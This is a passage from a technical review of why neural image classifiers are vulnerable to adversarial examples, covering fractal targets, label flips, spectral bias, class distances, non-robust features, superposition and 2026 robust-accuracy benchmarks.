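In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) used fractals as targets. To construct the Cantor set, one starts with the interval [0,1] and removes the middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n rounds. Points in the remaining intervals have label 1, and points in the removed parts have label −1. In the "coarse" version of the problem, the negative examples come from all the rounds, so a shallow network that captures only the first few rounds gets many labels right. In the "fine" version, all the negative examples come from the last round.

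They proved that on a fine enough version, the gradient of the average loss at a random start is exactly zero with high probability. The intervals left after many rounds have a tiny total length, so probably no unit has a breakpoint inside any of them, and the network is linear on each. Within each interval, the positive examples lie symmetrically around the negative ones. A linear function therefore has the same average on both, so no small change to the weights helps.

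For a network of depth 5 and width 100, with a failure probability of 5%, the theorem requires 39 rounds, which leave intervals about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ wide. Double-precision arithmetic cannot distinguish points near 1 that are so close together.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz ran their experiments on a much coarser fractal, a two-dimensional Cantor set with five rounds, made up of 4⁵ = 1024 small rectangles. They trained each network on 50,000 examples for a million steps of Adam, a common variant of stochastic gradient descent. On the coarse version, a wide enough network of depth 5 had almost no error on 5,000 test points, and deeper networks did better than shallow ones. The accuracy of the best depth-5 network fell sharply as they moved the negative examples towards the last rounds. Lack of data probably doesn't explain the drop, since half of the examples spread over 1024 rectangles is about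 24 in each.

Two fractals made of five copies per round showed the same effect. The Sierpinski triangle did not, if the network was wide enough. It has three copies per round, so it contains only 243 small triangles after five rounds. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz suggest that this makes the problem easy. A network can thus learn a few hundred separate regions even when the examples emphasise the finest details.

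In *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved part of an earlier conjecture that gradient methods cannot train a deep network on any target that shallow networks cannot even roughly approximate. They showed that if even an enormously wide three-layer network can barely beat a constant guess on the target, then gradient descent from a standard random start barely lowers the loss of a deep network of reasonable size in any reasonable number of steps. Telgarsky's striped target meets this condition, so gradient descent fails on it even when the deep network could represent the target exactly.

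A short calculation shows why. The gradient for each weight depends on how well the target correlates with some function g of the input, and at a random start g is not very steep. Let the target alternate between 1 and −1 on stripes of width w, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of g. Between a point and the matching point in the next stripe, g changes by at most Lw. The contributions of the two stripes therefore almost cancel, and the average of the target times g is at most

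Lw/2.

For 1024 stripes this is about 0.0005·L, which is small but easy to detect. For 2⁴⁰ stripes it is about 5 × 10⁻¹³·L, which gives gradient descent almost no signal.

The proof assumes that the algorithm uses the exact gradient over the whole distribution, so it does not cover stochastic gradient descent. It also assumes a differentiable activation function, which the ReLU is not. Malach and colleagues cite a result by Abbe and Sandon that stochastic gradient descent with one example per step can, with a suitable network, simulate any efficient learning algorithm. As with the periodic neurons, the obstacle applies only at very high frequencies. Neither the theorem nor the calculation rules out the possibility that training could find a network with a few dozen flips.

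### Label flips between training images

The number of affine pieces gives only an upper bound on the number of label flips. In *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the flips directly. They drew a straight line between two random training images and counted the stretches on which the network's prediction stays the same. With n stretches, the label flips n − 1 times.

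For ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, the average over all their training settings developed like this:

| Epoch | Stretches per line | Gap between training and test error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | not applicable |
| 20 | 3.14 | 11.2 |
| 60 | 3.10 | 18.2 |
| 100 | 3.25 | 30.4 |
| 200 | 3.26 | 31.6 |

Some of these flips are unavoidable. Two random images from ten equally common classes have different labels 90% of the time, so a network that fits its training labels must have at least 1.9 stretches on average. The trained networks had only about 1.4 more.

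Across different learning rates, batch sizes and weight penalties, networks with fewer stretches also had a smaller gap between training and test error. The correlation was 0.98 for each of three architectures on CIFAR-10, and 0.78 or higher for nine architectures on ImageNet. Large learning rates and small batches led to fewer stretches.

Li and colleagues also proved that, for networks with one hidden layer and squared loss, the average number of stretches is at most of order N/(r²η), where N is the number of training points, r is the length of the shortest one and η is the learning rate. The proof assumes that training has reached a state in which the curvature of the loss is about 1/η, as often happens in experiments. The bound is far above the measured counts. With 50,000 images and a learning rate of 0.1, it would be at least 163, ignoring constants, even if every image had the greatest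 possible length, that of a completely white image. Li and colleagues note that the factor N is unavoidable in the worst case, where N points lie on a line and their labels alternate.

The method gives limited evidence about adversarial examples. Li and colleagues use predictions at points along the line, so they could miss a very short stretch between points, whereas Hanin and Rolnick calculate exactly and miss nothing. More importantly, an attacker would not choose the direction from one image to another. Li and colleagues did not measure robustness, and they counted regions partly because the true margin is too hard to compute.

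### Raising the frequency on purpose

If oscillation causes adversarial examples, a network with more high-frequency content should have smaller margins, other things being equal. The closest tests so far are inconclusive.

In *Comparing Spectral Bias and Robustness For Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Kammonen, Liang and colleagues (2024) used two methods to train the same architecture, a network with 1024 hidden units that compute cosines and can therefore represent high frequencies directly. The first method was stochastic gradient descent. The second, adaptive random Fourier features, tries random changes to the units' frequencies, keeps the promising ones, and then solves for the best output weights.

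On a rapidly varying function of one variable, gradient descent left almost all of its error in the high frequencies, while the other method left about equal errors in the high and low frequencies. Both methods used the same architecture, so the training method caused the spectral bias in this case.

Kammonen and colleagues then trained both kinds of network to the same accuracy on MNIST and added random noise to the test images. The networks trained by gradient descent lost accuracy faster when the noise was on 50 pixels, but the other networks did when it was on all 784, unless the researchers also used noisy images to decide when to stop training. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar. They call the noise an adversarial attack, but they did not search for the worst perturbation, and random noise is a poor way to gauge the margin in many dimensions. They measured the spectral bias only on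 the one-variable function, so it is also uncertain how much the digit classifiers differed in frequency.

*SinBasis Networks* (2025) adds fixed sine transforms to networks that analyse spectrograms and tests them with deliberate perturbations. It reports lower errors than in standard convolutional networks for perturbations of up to 0.05. The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which moves every coordinate by ε, up or down according to the gradient at the starting point. A single step like this can make an oscillating function look much less vulnerable than it is. On the twenty-unit tent network, a step of 8/255 jumps over about 32 label flips and is almost as likely to end on the original label as on the other.

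High frequencies are also harder to build into a network than one might expect. *Spectral Bottleneck in Sinusoidal Representation Networks* (2025) found that networks with sine activations have little high-frequency content at the start of training, and that adding noise to the weights increases it. Noise reduced the high-frequency content of the hand-built sawtooth, which depended on precise weights.

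*Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) starts with a network that computes a sawtooth. Training adjusts the position of each tent's peak instead of the raw weights, so a network of depth d keeps 2^d affine pieces throughout. The output is a weighted sum of the triangle waves from all layers, and the waves must shrink exponentially from each layer to the next.

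With such small waves, many pieces need not mean many flips. For example, the sum

T(x)/4 + T²(x)/16 + … + T¹⁰(x)/4¹⁰

has 1024 affine pieces on [0,1], but it follows the parabola x − x² so closely that it crosses any threshold at most twice. To learn whether oscillation itself reduces the margin, an experimenter would have to control the number of label flips, keep the accuracy fixed and search for the smallest successful perturbation.

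### Few flips and noisy labels

The piece counts and the failures on high-frequency targets are good evidence that gradient training rarely produces a network that oscillates nearly as much as the function class permits. The sawtooth construction alone therefore doesn't explain adversarial examples in ordinary trained networks.

One reply is that an attacker needs only one flip in the right direction. The averaging network from the example with a hundred clusters is fragile, yet it has at most three affine pieces on any line. Margins can be small everywhere even when counts are low on random lines or on lines between images. On this view, trained networks can still be fragile, but rapid oscillation is no longer the explanation.

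Another reply is that real datasets contain wrong labels, and fitting them forces a network to become less smooth. Rahaman and colleagues tested this with two classes of MNIST digits. To each label they added a wave, β·sin(k‖x‖), where ‖x‖ is the length of the image, k sets the frequency and β the strength. They then measured the network's error against the clean labels on held-out images. Slow waves raised even the lowest error reached during training. With faster waves, the error fell to a low level as the network learned the clean labels, then rose as it fitted the wave.

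In a follow-up experiment, they added noise made up mostly of rapidly varying functions and tracked the network's frequencies. The network matched the clean labels after about 200 steps, then gradually took on the high frequencies of the noise. So spectral bias delays the fitting of noise but does not prevent it, and a network trained until it fits every label ends up less smooth than one stopped early. This agrees with Bubeck and Sellke's law for noisy labels.

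But the waves in the first experiment were slow by the standards of adversarial examples. At k = 0.5, which Rahaman and colleagues count among the higher frequencies, one full cycle takes a Euclidean distance of 12.6, about 14 times as far as an 8/255 perturbation can move an MNIST image. Randomly wrong labels are more demanding, because a network that fits them has to change its prediction between an image and its mislabeled neighbours, however close they are.

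## Measurements on image classifiers

Wrong labels can force a network to flip its prediction over short distances. Correct labels could do the same if images of different classes lay very close together. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between classes in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*.

### Distances between classes

Yang and colleagues measured the l-infinity distance from each training image and each test image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances in four collections. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a nine-class subset of ImageNet.

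| Dataset | Usual ε | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair | Closest training pair with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

The figures for the true labels leave out a few images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. Some are very noisy, and others are identical pictures with two different labels, such as cat and dog.

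If two images are at least 2ε apart, a boundary can lie at least ε from both. All four collections meet this condition. In CIFAR-10, a boundary halfway between the closest pair would be 0.106, or 27 brightness steps, from each image, while the usual perturbation is 8 steps.

Picking the nearest class is therefore a robust rule for these images. Yang and colleagues also proved that if the classes are at least 2r apart, such a rule can use class scores that have a Lipschitz constant of only 1/r and still differ by at least 2 at every data point.

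For these images, an accurate and robust function exists, and the labels do not alternate between neighbouring images at the scale of the usual perturbations. But the last column of the table shows that we can learn little from this about the space between the images. CIFAR-10 would pass the same test with random labels, because its closest training pair would still be 0.125 apart, twice the required distance. The images are far apart whatever their labels. The average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label is 0.479 with the true labels and 0.476 with random ones.

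Human vision is better evidence that the true label stays constant around an image. People supply the labels, and small perturbations do not affect their judgement. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) takes this as proof that accurate and robust classifiers are possible for many tasks, but warns that such a classifier may not be learnable from the available data.

### The same architecture with and without the test images

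Yang and colleagues checked whether ordinary architectures can represent a robust classifier by training networks on the test images as well. On CIFAR-10, a 40-layer wide residual network reached 100.00% accuracy on unperturbed images and 99.99% under attack. The figures for SVHN were 100.00% and 99.90%, and for a smaller convolutional network on MNIST they were 99.99% and 99.98%. A stronger attack might find more errors, so these results don't prove robustness, but they are good evidence that the architectures can represent classifiers that are both accurate and robust on these images.

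When trained without the test images, the same CIFAR-10 architecture did much worse. Ordinary training gave 93.81% accuracy on unperturbed test images and 0.00% under attack, and the network was just as fragile on its own training images. Adversarial training gave 83.51% on unperturbed test images and 43.51% under attack. On the training set, however, the adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93% of the perturbed images, so most of its errors on new images are failures to generalise.

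Dropout, which switches off random units during training to improve generalisation, narrowed this difference. Yang and colleagues combined it with TRADES, a method that penalises changes in the output between an image and its perturbed version. Accuracy on perturbed CIFAR-10 test images rose from 48.58% to 52.32%, and the difference in accuracy between training and test images fell from 43 to 26 percentage points. On SVHN, adding dropout to a version of TRADES with a weaker penalty raised accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%.

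The robust networks were also much less steep near the test images. Yang and colleagues estimated a local Lipschitz constant around each image, and the average was 426 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 26 after adversarial training and 13 after the stronger version of TRADES. They conclude that the loss of accuracy under robust training comes from current methods and is not inherent in the data. The networks trained on the test images support this conclusion for those images, but they do not show that the 50,000 training images contain enough information to find a network that is both accurate and robust.

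### Random and adversarial perturbations

Sutton and colleagues also ran their test with 2,000 random perturbations per image on datasets other than CIFAR-10, including ImageNet with two ready-made classifiers. The noise columns in the table show how often at least one random perturbation changed the label when the perturbations were up to two, five or ten times as long as the adversarial one.

| Test images | Share with an adversarial example | Flipped by noise, 2× | 5× | 10× |
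|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

The first three rows show medians over the two-class problems, and the noise columns include only images that have an adversarial example. Training images gave almost the same results.

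For 97% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images, none of 2,000 random perturbations five times as long as the adversarial one changed the label. Points with another label therefore very probably fill less than 0.2% of the ball around such an image. This rules out dense oscillation in all directions. If the label alternated rapidly in every direction, with flips about as far apart as the adversarial perturbation is long, about half of the random perturbations would have landed on the wrong label.

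This test could still miss oscillation along a few directions. In 3072 dimensions, a random perturbation five times as long as the adversarial one typically moves the image only 0.09 times the adversarial length along any given direction. For example, the tent networks that take the mean of the pixels as input flip often but hardly react to noise. The test could also miss very thin pockets of wrong labels.

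The images cannot all lie extremely close to a boundary, though. Sutton and colleagues analysed a classifier whose boundary gets ever closer to typical inputs as the dimension grows. For that classifier, the probability that random noise flips a label stays constant as the dimension grows, instead of falling exponentially.

A single flat boundary doesn't fit the measurements either. Noise ten times as long as the adversarial perturbation would have to move a CIFAR-10 image 5.5 standard deviations towards such a boundary to reach it. With 2,000 attempts per image, noise would flip the label of about 3 images in 100,000, but Sutton and colleagues found flips for 40.6% of images. The boundaries may curve, or the attack may have missed the shortest perturbation and so overestimated the distance to the boundary. An overestimate by a factor of 1.6 would be enough to explain the 40.6%.

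Sutton and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on images with added random noise. Even large amounts of noise barely reduced the networks' vulnerability to attack, and their accuracy fell sharply.

### Which directions have small margins

Von Berg and colleagues found that a classifier's average margin grows with its width, but a single distance per image does not show which directions flip the label. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the margin separately in different sets of directions. For each set, they searched for the shortest perturbation, in Euclidean length, that changed the label in those directions alone.

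The first experiment used artificial data in 100 dimensions, where the two classes differed along one direction and all the others contained noise. A ReLU network with ten hidden layers of 500 units had a median margin of 2.5 along the informative direction and 102 within a set of three directions perpendicular to it. The network's boundary separated the classes along the informative direction, and its output was nearly insensitive to changes in the others.

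In a second artificial dataset, the network could separate the two classes using either of two coordinates. The first coordinate was c for one class and −c for the other, so one straight boundary across it was enough. The second took twelve values, spaced 10 apart, with alternating labels, so classifying by it required eleven flips. The remaining 98 coordinates contained noise.

For c below 0.2, the trained networks used the alternating pattern and depended very little on the first coordinate. Above 0.5, they switched abruptly to the straight boundary. At c = 1, that boundary is at most about 1 away from a typical input, whereas the alternating pattern could have kept every boundary 5 away. Training therefore produced the function with fewer flips despite its smaller margin, which is consistent with the spectral bias found in other experiments. Different random starts gave the same result.

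Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training tends to connect examples of the same class by straight paths whenever possible. In their experiment, ordinary training produced eleven flips when the only alternative was a very weak cue. But the flips were far apart, and in this case they made the network more robust.

The discrete cosine transform writes a real image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. When margins were measured along these patterns, networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins for coarse patterns and large margins for fine ones. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 had much more even margins.

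To find out whether the data or the architecture caused this, they swapped the coarse and fine patterns in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins largely swapped too, so the small margins were now in the fine patterns. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with the fine patterns removed. This network became insensitive to fine patterns, but its accuracy on the original images fell by only about 3 percentage points. A network trained on the unfiltered images got only 27% of the filtered images right.

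These interventions are strong evidence that the data determine which directions have small margins. They do not explain why the smallest margins are so small.

Training on perturbed images can also change the boundary very locally. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced 100 of a CIFAR-10 network's training images with adversarial versions that kept the correct label, then trained the network a little more. The margins of those 100 images grew substantially in the direction of the original attack, while the margins of 1,000 unmodified images changed much less. Test accuracy was still 90%.

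### Coarse and fine perturbations

The cosine patterns differ in image frequency, which does not determine how often the label flips as a pattern grows stronger.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 test images and recorded the error rate. The patterns were fixed in advance, not fitted to the network, and on average they changed each pixel by more than 16/255. An ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest image frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but increased them at the very lowest.

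There was a similar tradeoff with ordinary image corruptions. After adversarial training, accuracy rose from 54% to 69% on images with isolated wrong pixels and from 57% to 80% on images with glass-like blur. Accuracy fell from 90% to 73% on images with simulated fog, which mostly changes coarse patterns.

Yin and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network were spread evenly across image frequencies, whereas natural images consist mostly of coarse patterns. For the adversarially trained network, the perturbations were concentrated in coarse patterns. An attacker can still use coarse patterns when fine detail is removed, which helps to explain why defences that remove it, such as JPEG compression, don't work.

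Maiya and colleagues found that perturbations for ImageNet networks were already concentrated in low and middle image frequencies before adversarial training. They also tested how much networks depend on coarse patterns by randomly deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training. Accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 35 on ImageNet.

The model matters as well as the dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that networks that rely more on coarse patterns have coarser adversarial perturbations. According to *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025), attacks on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, work mainly through low and middle image frequencies, even on CIFAR-10. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models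 for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) finds that an ordinary vision transformer trained on ImageNet relies less on fine patterns than an ordinary CIFAR-10 model.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) restricted attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to either coarse or fine patterns. With ε = 8/255 and 400 samples, both kinds of attack succeeded in at least 79% of cases, so coarse perturbations can be adversarial too.

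### Non-robust features

A non-robust feature is a property of the input that predicts the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. The cue in the ceiling-function problem is an artificial example. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used a relabelling experiment to look for such features in real images.

The experiment starts with a trained network and an image, say of a cat. The researchers perturb the image slightly until the network classifies it as a dog, then label it "dog". To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled. The researchers train a new network on this dataset and test it on unperturbed images with their correct labels. The new network learns to classify these clean images correctly, according to the summary in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025).

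The network cannot have learned this from the visible content of the training images, because a picture of a cat labelled "dog" would train it to label cats as dogs. The perturbations must therefore contain information that also predicts the labels of real images.

Yin and colleagues found other evidence that barely visible patterns can be informative. They trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on images that kept only very fine detail. People could hardly see anything in these images, but the networks classified more than 50% of them correctly. With only the coarsest patterns, which looked like blobs of colour, accuracy was above 30%.

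However, the relabelling experiment does not show where the information comes from. The perturbations were produced using a network that had already learned the correct classes, so they may reflect how that network represents the classes as well as properties of the images. Success with one set of perturbations also does not show that every adversarial perturbation contains useful information.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues object that this line of work does not identify the features or explain how networks build boundaries from them. They also mention a rival explanation, published at about the same time, that networks use non-robust features because training prefers simple functions. Their own dataset illustrates this. Its two informative coordinates each predict the label perfectly, and whether the network uses the fragile one depends on training.

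### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis propose that adversarial examples arise from how networks store features. In their account, a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 20 units has only 20 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than 20 features if the directions overlap and few features are active at once, which is called superposition. The overlaps normally cause little trouble, but an attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features so that their effects on a target feature add up.

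Suppose 50 features each overlap with the target by 0.1. Raising one feature by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the target's activation, and raising all 50 by that amount adds 0.5. If the contributions had random signs, their total would typically be about 0.07 in size. As with the linear classifier, many small contributions add up in the same direction, and no oscillation is necessary.

To test the idea, Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. The less often each feature was active, the more features the networks represented. Across 30 networks trained with different levels of feature activity, vulnerability to perturbations of 10% of the average input length generally rose with the number of features per hidden unit. It dropped at one point, where the features were arranged in opposite pairs.

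They then trained the same kind of network on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. These networks were more robust and represented fewer features per hidden unit, and their features overlapped about half as much on average. But the networks were often more robust than the number of features alone would predict, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter too.

Superposition is harder to measure in an image classifier because nobody knows the full list of features. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of learned features, to compare ImageNet classifiers that others had trained to resist Euclidean perturbations of different sizes. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, as one would expect if those networks had less superposition.

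This result is indirect, since adversarial training may make activations easier to reconstruct for some other reason. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot vary superposition directly in a real classifier, so they have shown its effect on robustness only in the small networks. They consider superposition at least one cause of adversarial examples and possibly the main one.

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, found no fundamental change in the sparse features of a vision transformer after adversarial training. This suggests that the effect Gorton and Lewis reported may not extend to every kind of robust training. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Gao and colleagues used a different architecture and trained it on coarse and fine image corruptions.

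Gorton and Lewis think superposition also explains the relabelling experiment. An adversarial perturbation activates overlapping combinations of parts of the network that are useful for real images, so a new network trained on such perturbations also learns something useful. On this account, features are fragile because of how the network stores them, even when each one reflects a real property of the data.

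### Robust accuracy in 2026

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after an attack. *RobustBench*, a public benchmark and leaderboard, measures it with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, some using the network's gradients and some only its outputs. Since any attack can miss an adversarial example, the result is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

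CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists 71.1% as the highest accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. That network, a wide residual network that Peng and others published in 2023, labels about 93.3% of unperturbed images correctly, so the attack lowers its accuracy by about 22 percentage points. CodeSOTA tracks only three results for this benchmark, so other networks may have scored higher. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 27% to 64% accuracy under attack for the CIFAR-10 networks it compares.

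For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* lists MeanSparse Swin-L, a large transformer, with 78.80% accuracy on unperturbed images and 62.12% under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. The highest robust accuracy in its ImageNet comparison is about 64%.

Robust networks are also somewhat less accurate on unperturbed images. In the *VanillaBench* comparison on CIFAR-10, no robust network was as accurate on these images as an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. Where the architectures matched directly, the gap was 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points.
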